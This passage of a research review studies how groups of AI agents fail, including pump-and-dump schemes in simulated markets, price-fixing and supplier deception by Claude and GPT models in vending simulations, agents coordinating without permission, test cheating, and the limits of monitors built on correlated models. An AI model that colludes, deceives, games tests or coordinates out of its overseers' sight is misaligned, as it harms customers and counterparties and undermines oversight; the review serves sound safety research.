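where the sum covers every pair of memories. The first term removes agents whose memory is about to change, and the sum adds those that end up with memory *k*. For most models and word pairs, the equation gives one of two results. Either agreement on the losing word is unstable, so that a small disturbance is enough to end it, or agreement on either word is stable but the population starts on the side that leads to the winner. Large Llama populations were an exception for two word pairs, "old" and "young" and "less" and "more", where they often never agreed at all.

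Testing one agent, or one small group, can therefore wrongly predict what a larger group will do. Llama agents preferred "straight" when they had no memories, and populations switched to "gay" only when they had at least six members. Individual bias also poorly predicts what different models will do. All four models had nearly the same initial leaning between "her" and "his", but two converged on "her" and two on "his".

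The finding comes from a very simple task in which all the agents ran on the same model and any two could meet. When agents also gave short reasons for their choices, a bias still arose among neutral agents and grew with the population. The study has not yet established whether reversals also occur in that version.

### How many harmful agents can a group tolerate?

Group size also matters when some members do harm on purpose. *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a financial market with 100 to 2,000 agents that traded and exchanged messages over a social network for 30 days. Some agents ran a pump-and-dump scheme, talking up an asset to raise its price. The market counted as collapsed if the harmful messages spread widely and, on the same day, prices became badly distorted or trading became very difficult.

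With 100 agents, half the runs collapsed when 4.7 per cent of the agents were harmful, or about 5 agents. With 2,000, it took only 2.2 per cent, but that was 44 agents. Across the six sizes tested, the number needed grew roughly in proportion to

(number of agents)^0.78,

so doubling the population raised the number needed by about 71 per cent. A market in which 3 per cent of agents are harmful would usually survive with 100 agents and usually collapse with 2,000. If the number of harmful agents stayed the same, though, they did less damage in a larger market. Below the point of collapse, doubling the population cut the severity of the disruption by almost half.

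The structure of the network mattered more than how readily agents followed one another. Doubling the average number of connections lowered the share needed for collapse by 1.7 percentage points, while making agents more conformist hardly changed it. This is compatible with De Marzo and colleagues' finding that strong conformity can trap a population in a view its members dislike, because the agents in that study already saw everyone's opinion and information had no further to spread.

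These results concern groups with planted bad members, so they don't show group misalignment in the strict sense. Most of the agents followed simple rules, and the pattern was similar when Zhang and colleagues removed the language models. The kind of manipulation also mattered, since the market never collapsed when the harmful agents faked trading volume instead, even when they made up 12 per cent of the population.

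### When gossip and reciprocity stop working

Groups restrain their members partly through gossip and reciprocity, which may fail as the group grows. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, proposed a way to predict when this will happen. They write the effect of a mechanism in a population of *N* agents as

*E*(*N*) = Σ *q*(*N*) × Δ(*N*) + interactions.

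Here *q* is how often a piece of information reaches a decision, and Δ is how much it changes that decision. The sum covers every route the information can take, and the last term accounts for routes that affect one another.

Reciprocity shows why *q* matters. If agents are paired at random, the chance that an agent's next partner is the same as its last is 1 in 4 in a group of 5, but 1 in 39 in a group of 40. An agent that defects in the larger group will probably not meet its victim again soon. In Wu and Xiao's simulations of agents with fixed rules, cooperation based on reciprocity collapsed at a group size between 20 and 40. It recovered when agents kept the same partners.

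Gossip failed for a similar reason. A victim of defection told four random agents, however large the group was. As the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions in which an agent had heard relevant gossip fell from 75 to 1.3 per cent, and defectors went almost unpunished. When agents with the same rules had a public record instead, this share stayed at about 93 per cent and punishment continued as before.

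Gossip failed at a population size proportional to the number of agents who hear a message multiplied by how long they remember it. Two systems with different values but the same product both failed at about 63 agents. This relationship held only when agents could store unlimited reports. It failed in an earlier test with limited memory, probably because new reports pushed out old ones.

Wu and Xiao also ran a small test with language models and one agent programmed to defect. In a group of 8, its defection led to ten sanctions, some against agents that had punished others. In a group of 64, the gossip reached none of 945 decisions.

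Even when information reaches agents in a large group, its wording may weaken its effect. When a report gave only the number of complaints about a partner, Wu and Xiao found no sign that the stated population size changed the response. When the report also gave the percentage, population size did matter. Five complaints are 12.5 per cent of a group of 40 but 0.5 per cent of a group of 1,000. All the tests with language models used one kind of game. The method also predicts the type of failure better than its exact size. For one model built by other researchers, cooperation failed at a population 2 to 2.5 times larger than Wu and Xiao had predicted.

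Larger groups can also have more trouble combining their work. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. Larger swarms merged a smaller share of their proposed changes into the main version of the code, and the share fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and merged most of its changes.

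### Why copies of one model fail together

Copies of one model tend to make the same choices, as they did in Anthropic's pricing game, because they can differ only in their instructions and what they have seen. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 of the 30 agents, which all started work at the same time, created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program and ran into similar problems, even though they could talk to each other.

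Similarity between agents helps when they need to make the same choice, as in the naming game, but hurts when they need to make different ones, as in a queue for computing time. When Anthropic's agents all defected at once in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, none got the gain a lone defector would have had.

Similar agents also make their mistakes at the same time. Suppose each of ten agents makes a certain mistake 10 per cent of the time. If they decide independently, the chance that most of them make it together is about 1 in 6,800. If they always make the same choice, all ten make it together one time in ten. The average number of mistakes is the same either way, but a system that can tolerate one or two failures may break down when ten happen at once.

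Anderson argues that this applies to misbehaviour too. One agent may spread a bad idea to others, or many agents may read the same website or work in the same codebase and find something there that makes them all misbehave. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents may have the same fault, so Anderson recommends monitors from a different family of models. This is plausible, but Anderson does not report an experiment comparing the two kinds of monitor. Anthropic expects agents in real use to be more varied than those in its tests, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude.

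### Does mixing models help?

There is little direct evidence on whether groups that mix different models are safer. Flint and colleagues tested only groups of one model. Okawa found less bias in groups whose members had different temperatures, but those agents all ran on the same model.

The best evidence on groups of different models comes from Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending machines at one location and can email one another. Andon Labs has tested several combinations of models. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five games between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 proposed every price-fixing agreement. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did.

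A mixed group can therefore form a cartel, but a member that refuses to join makes it hard to sustain, because customers in the Arena almost always buy the cheapest product. Some members also broke agreements they had made. In a later game with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 also broke agreements with its rivals.

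None of these games was also run with copies of a single model, so it is unclear whether mixing models made collusion rarer. GPT-5.5 may have refused regardless of which models it played with. Running the same game with three copies of each model and with every mixture of them could separate these explanations.

### Three ways to train agents for groups

How developers reward agents during training may affect how the agents later behave in groups. Anderson compares three kinds of training, each likely to produce different failures.

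*Subagent training* teaches agents to carry out tasks that a coordinating agent gives them. It rewards cooperation, but it may also teach agents to defer to other agents when they shouldn't. OpenAI believes this training played an important part in the 2026 cyberattack in which its agents followed their peers. Anthropic's agents also coordinated without permission in a separate, apparently less serious incident. It is not publicly confirmed that Anthropic trains its models this way, so the incident can't yet show whether subagent training is the cause.

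*Training with individual credit* rewards each agent for its own contribution to a joint task. Agents may then learn to look useful instead of helping the team. Suppose four agents share a reward of 100 according to how much a judge thinks each has contributed. One of them hides a useful tool from the others, which lowers the team's reward to 90 but raises its own share from 25 to 30 per cent, so it receives 27 instead of 25. Anderson expects such training to encourage free riding, false claims of credit and hidden work, but bases this prediction on the incentives, not on an experiment.

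*Competitive training* rewards agents for doing better than others or for making money. It could teach agents both to resist exploitation and to exploit others. Some evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave one model related training and removed it from the next.

### What happened when Anthropic removed the training

Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all behaved badly in Andon Labs' vending simulations. They formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 partly explains why. Opus 4.7 had been trained in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, so it left the training out of Opus 4.8.

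Anderson writes that the bad behaviour then disappeared. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a less complete success, with no deception or attempts to gain power over rivals found, but Opus 4.8 still fixed prices. In one game it agreed to a rival's proposal, raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent and later noted that the collusion had held perfectly.

The new model was also much worse at business. The balances below come from Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The "effort" setting controls how much a model reasons.

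| | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Final balance at maximum effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| Final balance at high effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Deception and power-seeking | Yes | None found |
| Price-fixing | Yes | Yes, but less often |

Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and it accepted prices roughly twice as high from honest ones. Anthropic attributes the weaker results to Opus 4.8 being easier to scam and worse at negotiating. The loss of training can't fully explain the drop at maximum effort, because Opus 4.8 did much better when it reasoned less. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the model's working memory, so it had to summarise its notes more often and forgot more.

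The comparison is evidence that training affects dishonesty, but Opus 4.8 may differ from Opus 4.7 in other ways, and a model that manages its business badly may have fewer chances to exploit anyone. Opus 4.8's reasons for declining bad actions were also not reassuring, because it tended to mention the risk of punishment, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had often mentioned ethics. Opus 4.8 was also often aware that it was in a simulation, and it might act differently if it thought real people could be hurt.

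Some of the bad behaviour returned with the next model, Fable 5, which lied to a supplier about a competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If both models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also had more opportunities to collude because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but Andon Labs found that the share of emails in which it tried to coordinate was still more than double that of Opus 4.8.

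By September 2026, the pattern had changed again. Andon Labs (2026), in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, describes four Arena games in which none of the three models colluded but all of them deceived suppliers. For example, Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Opus 4.8 had fixed prices but, as far as the testers could find, deceived no one. Collusion and deception therefore don't always rise and fall together, and a developer that reduces one still has to test for the other.

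### Communication, incentives and other factors

Five other factors also affect how often groups fail:

| Factor | Direction | Main evidence | How far it extends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Helps agents cooperate, whether or not the cooperation is wanted | Anthropic's sellers agreed on minimum prices by round 3 in private, while Piatti and colleagues' agents overused resources 22 per cent more without discussion | Agents can also coordinate by watching public prices |
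| Incentives | Rivalry makes agents more aggressive | A threat of removal raised the over-competition score for research proposals from 0.25 to 1.15 in Ma and colleagues' debates | The agents could compete only with words |
| Capability | No consistent direction | Mythos 5 ended 98 per cent of Anthropic's sabotage episodes in a truce, but often locked the others out first | Claude models only |
| Instructions | Small changes can have large effects | In Vaid's tests, 44 per cent of lone agents cheated when told that passing the tests meant acceptance, compared with 7 per cent in an earlier experiment without that sentence | One model, GPT-5.6 Luna |
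| Structure | Unequal power does harm, but hierarchy alone matters little | A "king" cut the survival of Borah's shared pool by 72.7 per cent, while hierarchy made little difference in Shen and colleagues' 90 consultancies | The two studies used very different tasks |

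## How can agents detect defection?

How much an agent can learn about defection depends on what it observes. In the public goods game described earlier, four agents should put a total of 40 tokens into the pot. If only 30 arrive, everyone can tell from the total that somebody held back, but not who.

An agent may see the others' *actions*, as the agents in GovSim did when they learned what each agent had caught. It may see only an *outcome*, such as the size of the pot or the level of a lake. It may receive *messages*, possibly false, about what agents have done. Or it may know an agent's *reputation*, a summary of how that agent has treated others. Economists call it *imperfect monitoring* when agents can't observe one another's choices with certainty.

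### Cheating or bad luck?

Agents can't reliably infer each other's actions from outcomes that also depend on chance. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem in a cartel whose members agree to limit their output. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce. A low price may mean that another firm produced more than agreed or that demand was weak.

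In a simplified version, each firm earns 2 per round while the cartel holds and 1 during a price war. A firm that secretly overproduces earns 3 in that round. The price drops below an agreed level 10 per cent of the time when no firm cheats and 50 per cent of the time when one does. Each drop starts a price war of fixed length. Firms care about their long-run average profit.

If wars last four rounds, honest firms cooperate for ten rounds on average, then fight for four. Their average profit per round is (10 × 2 + 4 × 1) ÷ 14, or about 1.714. Each firm earns 0.714 less than that in a round of war, so a whole war costs it 4 × 0.714, or about 2.86. Cheating raises the chance of a war by 40 percentage points, so its expected cost is 0.4 × 2.86 ≈ 1.14, which is more than the gain of 1 from cheating. If wars lasted three rounds, the expected cost would be only 0.92, and cheating would be profitable.

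These firms spend 4 of every 14 rounds in price wars even though nobody cheats. They can work out that nobody has cheated, because cheating is unprofitable. But if they forgave low prices for that reason, cheating would go unpunished and firms would start doing it. Cooperation therefore needs occasional punishment even among honest firms.

With more noise, deterring cheating can become impossible. If weak demand alone lowered the price 25 per cent of the time, and cheating still did so 50 per cent of the time, no price war would be long enough to deter cheating. Wars would take up so much time that firms would have little to lose by starting another. Similarly, the trading programs that Dou and colleagues simulated punished excessive trading only in markets with little noise.

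### Waiting for more evidence

Agents can reduce the effect of chance by watching for longer. Suppose the agents sharing a computer agree that each will ask for priority in a random 20 per cent of rounds. A single request proves nothing, because an honest agent makes some too. The table compares two tests for a defector that asks 40 per cent of the time:

| An agent fails if it makes | Honest agents that fail | Defectors that fail |
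|---|---|---|
| 4 or more requests in 10 rounds | 12% | 62% |
| 16 or more requests in 50 rounds | 3% | 90% |

The longer test makes fewer errors of both kinds, but it gives the defector 50 rounds to profit. Errors also build up with repeated testing, and after 20 of the longer tests, an honest agent has almost a 50% chance of having failed at least one.

Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) prove in *Test-then-Punish* that statistical tests can sustain cooperation among sufficiently patient players in games like this. They propose two methods. One updates the evidence after every round and keeps the chance of ever punishing an innocent player below a chosen limit, but it assumes that a defector behaves the same way throughout. The other tests each batch of rounds separately and also deters defectors that change their behaviour, but it does not guarantee such a limit over the whole game.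 The limit matters because punishment is permanent under both methods.

### Why most suspects may be innocent

Even a fairly accurate test can flag mostly innocent agents if defection is rare. Suppose 5 per cent of agents defect, and a test catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 10 per cent of honest agents. Among 1,000 agents, it flags 45 of the 50 defectors and 95 of the 950 honest agents. The share of flagged agents that are guilty is

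45 ÷ (45 + 95) = 32 per cent.

A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. If the group acts only against agents that fail both, the numbers are:

| | Defectors | Honest agents | Share that are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Failed one test | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Failed both tests | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |

Accusing only agents that fail two independent tests lets more defectors escape, 9.5 on average instead of 5. If only 1 per cent of agents defect, 8 per cent of the accused are guilty after one test and 45 per cent after two, so even two tests would accuse more innocent agents than guilty ones.

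### Is a second test independent?

If two copies of one model run the tests and always make the same mistakes, the second test adds nothing and the share stays at 32 per cent. Different prompts or random choices can make copies differ, but their errors still overlap. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured this overlap for 21 combinations of models and prompts that judged labels for online shopping. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means they always coincide.

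A standard formula converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they are worth

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent judges. With an average correlation of 0.36, the 21 judges were worth about 2.6.

Some studies suggest that choosing a model from another developer isn't enough to make its errors independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. The models were right over 90 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models and found that those from the same developer shared more errors. More accurate models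 also shared more errors, even when they came from different developers.

If errors on the test for defection were correlated to the same degree, the second test would help much less:

| Correlation between the two tests' errors | Share of agents failing both that are guilty |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 81% |
| 0.34 (different families in *SynthAVE*) | 52% |
| 0.53 (same family in *SynthAVE*) | 44% |
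| 0.56 (three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' test) | 43% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 32% |

The last column is only an illustration, because none of these studies asked models to detect defection. But it suggests that Anderson's advice to use monitors from a different model family would help less than one might hope. Hossain and colleagues did find a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open-weight ones, but the smaller models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so they would make poor monitors.

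Agreement among many judges can be misleading for the same reason. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 per cent. A second test is more likely to be independent if it uses different evidence, such as when one monitor reads an agent's messages and another checks the server's records.

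### Finding a liar among four scouts

Agents can also detect defection by comparing reports. In Anthropic's four-scout experiment, described earlier, one scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the listener's decisions, and nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable.

The scouts' reports overlapped, so contradictions could expose the liar. Suppose scout 1 says that traffic on a road is fast and scout 2 says it is slow. One of them must be wrong, but the listener can't tell which. If there is only one liar and scout 1 also contradicts scout 3 about another road, scout 1 must be the liar.

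Anthropic compared each model with two simple strategies. One trusted every scout and averaged their reports, while the other ignored a scout once it had contradicted two others. The difference between the two scores is how much a listener can gain by detecting the liar, and newer models achieved more of that gain.

The task was easier than many real ones because honest scouts never contradicted each other. If honest scouts sometimes made mistakes, a contradiction would no longer prove a lie, and the listener would face the same uncertainty as Green and Porter's firms. Also, if two liars gave the same false report and an honest scout contradicted them, the rule would remove the honest scout.

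### Distrusting an honest dissenter

That rule can penalize an honest agent even when nobody lies. Suppose three agents read the same outdated web page and a fourth reads the current one. The fourth agent contradicts all the others, so a listener that counts contradictions would ignore the only correct report. The listener would do better to check where each claim came from, because three reports based on the same page provide little more evidence than one.

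A dissenter may also reach a different conclusion without disputing any facts. In the hidden profiles described earlier, everyone's facts are true, but an agent can disagree with the group because it has a decisive fact the others lack. A listener should treat this differently from a contradiction, because the new fact adds to what the others have reported. If the listener dismisses the dissenter as unreliable, the group loses the information it most needs.

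Anthropic points out that human institutions make trust depend on the situation. Courts, for example, give less weight to witnesses with something to gain but protect a lone witness. Agents have few comparable institutions.

### Detecting collusion from behaviour

Members of a cartel have no reason to report one another, so customers or regulators usually have to detect collusion. One common method is a *price-variance screen*, which flags markets where prices are unusually stable. Firms in a cartel may avoid changing an agreed price when costs shift, since the others could mistake the change for cheating. But stable costs can also keep prices stable. The screen can also miss cartels of the kind Green and Porter described, whose price wars make prices more variable.

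Another method tests how sellers respond when one of them deviates. Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price and watched the other punish it. A regulator with access to both programs could map every response in advance. In a market with 15 possible prices, two programs that remember only the last round face 225 possible pairs of prices, and each pair determines the next. Punishment appears as a path from a price cut to a period of low prices, then back to the original prices. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) applies this kind of analysis, which requires no information about demand or the competitive price, to 1,800 pairs of programs.

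*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test that uses the data a seller's algorithm collects to check whether the seller could have earned more by consistently charging a different price. In the earlier example of three sellers with a cost of 10, each earns 2 when all charge 16, but one that charged 15 would earn 5. A colluding seller keeps passing up this profit, so it fails the test. A competitive seller with badly designed software may fail too.

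The result also depends on what the regulator knows about the seller's costs. If the cost could be as high as 15, charging 15 might earn the seller nothing, so its price of 16 would look reasonable. A follow-up paper, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), found in experiments that a regulator who knows very little about a seller's costs may fail to detect prices above the competitive level.

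Collusion may also leave traces in the way agents' actions depend on one another. Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, measured this with *mutual information*, the amount that knowing one agent's action reduces uncertainty about another's. For actions *x* and *y*, it is

Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) × log₂[*p*(*x*, *y*) ÷ (*p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*))],

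where the sum covers every pair of actions. If two players of rock-paper-scissors choose at random and independently, the mutual information is 0. If they choose at random but always match, it is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Bonjour and colleagues' method detected different levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and they also applied it to poker.

Mutual information can flag innocent agents, because two copies of a model that react to the same news will act alike without any agreement. It can also miss a simple cartel. If two sellers agree to charge 16 in every round, both prices are already certain, so learning one adds no information about the other and the mutual information is 0.

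One way to reduce such errors is to look for the benefits of collusion instead of similar behaviour, since agents can act alike without benefiting each other. *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) tested this approach in poker by measuring how much suspected partners gained from each other's decisions.

False positives become more of a problem as groups grow, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. A group of 100 has 4,950 pairs, so a test that wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent pairs would accuse nearly 250 of them. Collecting more data may not help. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that apparently honest bidders in a real auction were so strongly correlated that only a very high threshold would keep false positives to 5 per cent.

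The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* lists the detection of collusion from partial observations among the research it wants to fund.

### What reputation requires

When agents rarely meet the same partner twice, a victim can't punish a defector directly, but it can warn others. This works only if agents have lasting identities, someone remembers what they did, and enough reports are honest.

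Anthropic notes that AI agents enter a market with no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them, and that people can copy or repurpose an agent at will. If a defector can return under a new name, the group can protect itself only by distrusting all newcomers, including honest ones. A copy might also keep the original's good record, but that record is weak evidence of what the copy will do with different instructions.

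*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin et al., 2026) tests whether gossip can sustain cooperation among strangers. In its game, a donor can give up an amount *c* to provide another agent with a larger benefit *b*. No pair meets twice, and agents alternate between giving and receiving. If agents help only those who have never refused to help, a donor that gives up *c* now can expect *b* in the next round, which is worth *d* × *b* today, where *d* is the discount factor. Giving is therefore worthwhile if *d* ≥ *c*/*b*. For example, if *c* is 1 and *b* is 5, *d* must be at least 0.2.

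This reasoning works only if later donors know what happened. When only the donor and recipient saw the donor's choice, the four reasoning models that Zhu and colleagues tested never gave. When recipients could broadcast a message about the donor, in a tone ranging from praise to harsh criticism, these models gave 69 to 100 per cent of the time. They still mostly refused to give when they knew which round was last, as the theory predicts.

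The agents also coped with some dishonest gossip. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than these two, partly because they compared the gossip with their own experience. Replacing the messages with a 0 or 1 made cooperation drop sharply unless the agents shared a rule for which number meant approval.

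Gossip mattered much less in an earlier experiment. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, put 20 agents running on GPT-4o Mini in three social dilemmas. The agents kept notes and scores on one another and could choose whom to deal with again. The researchers then removed parts of this system to see which ones mattered:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
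|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The figures are rates of cooperation at the end of the runs. Agents in the energy-saving game did nearly as well without gossip, probably because they could meet the same partners again and rely on their own records. In Zhu and colleagues' game, such records were useless because agents never met the same partner twice. About 90 per cent of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive, so it may have helped agents find good partners more than it warned them about bad ones.

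Reputation can also fail when honest agents disagree. Suppose agent A refuses to help B because it has seen B defect. Agent C didn't see the defection, so it thinks A has refused to help a good agent and stops helping A. An agent that trusts A may then punish C, so one defection can start a chain of punishments among agents that all meant to cooperate.

Gossip can prevent this by bringing opinions closer together. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) studied how far gossip has to travel, using agents that learn by trial and error, not language models. Each agent formed opinions from what it saw and averaged them with those of agents within a set distance. This distance affected how much the agents cooperated in both games tested. In one game, where agents harvest apples that regrow, spreading reputations made them more peaceful and less likely to exhaust the supply. But each agent's reputation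 directly affected its reward, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would care about their reputations without that incentive. Averaging can also lead every agent to distrust an innocent one.

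## When do sanctions restore cooperation?

Identifying a defector changes little unless the defector is worse off as a result. A *sanction* is a penalty that a group imposes on an agent for defecting, such as a fine, exclusion or loss of reputation. Whether it works depends on how large it is and how often it falls on the agent that defected.

### How large must a fine be?

In the four-agent public goods game, an agent that keeps its tokens while the others contribute ends the round with 22 instead of 16, a gain of 6. Suppose a monitor fines each defector an amount *F* with probability *p*, but also mistakenly fines each cooperator *F* with probability *q*. A defector then expects 22 − *pF* and a cooperator expects 16 − *qF*, so defecting doesn't pay if

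(*p* − *q*) × *F* ≥ 6.

With a perfect monitor, restoring cooperation takes a fine of 6. If the monitor catches 90 per cent of defectors but also fines 10 per cent of cooperators, the fine must be 7.5. If it fined defectors and cooperators equally often, no fine would be large enough.

| Defectors fined | Cooperators fined | Smallest fine that deters | Cooperator's average loss | Cooperator's average payoff |
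|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 6 | 0 | 16 |
| 90% | 10% | 7.5 | 0.75 | 15.25 |
| 80% | 20% | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 70% | 30% | 15 | 4.5 | 11.5 |
| 60% | 40% | 30 | 12 | 4 |

In the last row, everyone cooperates and ends up with 4 tokens, compared with 10 if nobody had cooperated and there were no fines. If the fines are lost to the group, enforcing cooperation is worthwhile only when *p* is more than twice *q*. A group that shares out the fines avoids the overall loss, but innocent agents still pay them.

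False accusations are a bigger problem here than missed defectors. If a monitor catches only half the defectors but never accuses a cooperator, a fine of 12 can make up for the missed defectors, and no cooperator pays it.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar condition for deterring a cartel. The chance of a sanction times its cost must be at least the extra profit from colluding. This condition leaves out *q*, so it doesn't account for fines on innocent firms.

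### Who pays for punishment?

The calculation assumes that somebody collects the fine. If the agents have to collect it themselves, they usually pay to punish. In many experiments, an agent can spend 1 token to take 3 from another, so cancelling a free rider's gain of 6 tokens costs 2.

If the free rider then contributes its 10 tokens in the next round, each of the other three agents gains 4. The agent that punished it spent 2 tokens, so it ends up 2 ahead, while the two that did nothing are 4 ahead. Each agent therefore prefers that another do the punishing, and if all three wait, the free rider goes unpunished. This is the *second-order free-rider problem*. If the agents never meet again, the punisher spends 2 tokens and gets nothing back.

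The group could also punish members that fail to punish, but this is a burden too, so agents again have a reason to leave it to others. The problem is less serious when the threat of punishment deters agents, because they then seldom have to carry it out.

### What people do

People often punish even when they cannot benefit from it. Fehr and Gächter (2002) regrouped their participants every round so that a punisher never met the same free rider again, but many still paid to punish. Drawing on this work and a later study, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that people contributed an average of 3.0 of their 20 tokens in the final round without punishment and 15.2 with it.

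The later study, by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), compared 16 cities and found that in some of them, participants also punished people who had contributed generously. This *antisocial punishment* may be revenge by free riders on the cooperators who had punished them. It raises *q* in the deterrence condition and weakens the incentive to contribute, because contributing no longer protects anyone from punishment.

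Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let people choose in each round whether to join a group that allowed punishments and rewards or one that allowed neither. Many preferred the group without sanctions at first, but by the final rounds 92.9 per cent chose the group with them, according to *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that managed fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she observed that those that had lasted for generations tended to use *graduated sanctions*, which start small and increase for repeated or serious offences.

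The deterrence condition helps explain why this suits an unreliable monitor. Suppose the monitor that flags 90 per cent of defectors and 10 per cent of cooperators warns an agent the first time it flags it, and fines it only if it flags it again in the next round. If the monitor's errors are independent, it fines 81 per cent of agents that defect in both rounds and 1 per cent of agents that cooperate in both. Defecting twice gains 12, and the difference between the two rates is 0.8, so the fine must be at least 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 to deter it. An agent that cooperates in both rounds then loses an average of 0.15 in total, compared with 1.5 if the monitor fines agents 7.5 every time it flags them.

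This leniency lets an agent profit by defecting in only one of the two rounds, because it gains 6 while its expected fine rises by only 1.2. Keeping warnings on record for longer would make this less attractive, but honest agents would then build up mistaken warnings too.

### Which models punish and which free ride?

Before language models, researchers studied sanctions with simulated agents that learned from rewards. Köster and colleagues (2022) had such agents learn to avoid a poisonous berry whose effects were delayed. The agents learned better when the group also punished eating a harmless berry, because the extra rule gave them more practice at enforcing and obeying rules. Vinitsky and colleagues (2023) built agents that observed which acts the group punished and earned a reward for punishing the same acts. The reward gives each agent its own incentive to punish, but agents trained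 this way will enforce any rule the group already enforces, good or bad.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave language models the same choice of groups that Gürerk and colleagues had given people. Seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds. Members of the group with sanctions received 20 extra tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent gave the recipient 1 token as a reward or took away 3 as a punishment. The agents could not communicate or recognise one another from round to round.

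| | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 | Near 0% (final rounds) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% |

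Free riders here are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer. All the models preferred rewards to punishment, and those that cooperated most reliably hardly punished. Their cooperation probably didn't depend on deterrence, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have restrained a determined free rider. The o1-preview and o3-mini figures in the table come from one run each.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that reasoning models were more likely to free ride. Later results suggest that the divide is between older and newer models instead. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas and found that the newer ones nearly always defected in a single round, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, often cooperated, and even it free rode about 80 per cent of the time in the public goods game. The instructions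 may explain part of the difference between the two studies, because Tewolde and colleagues told agents to maximise their own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave them no goal.

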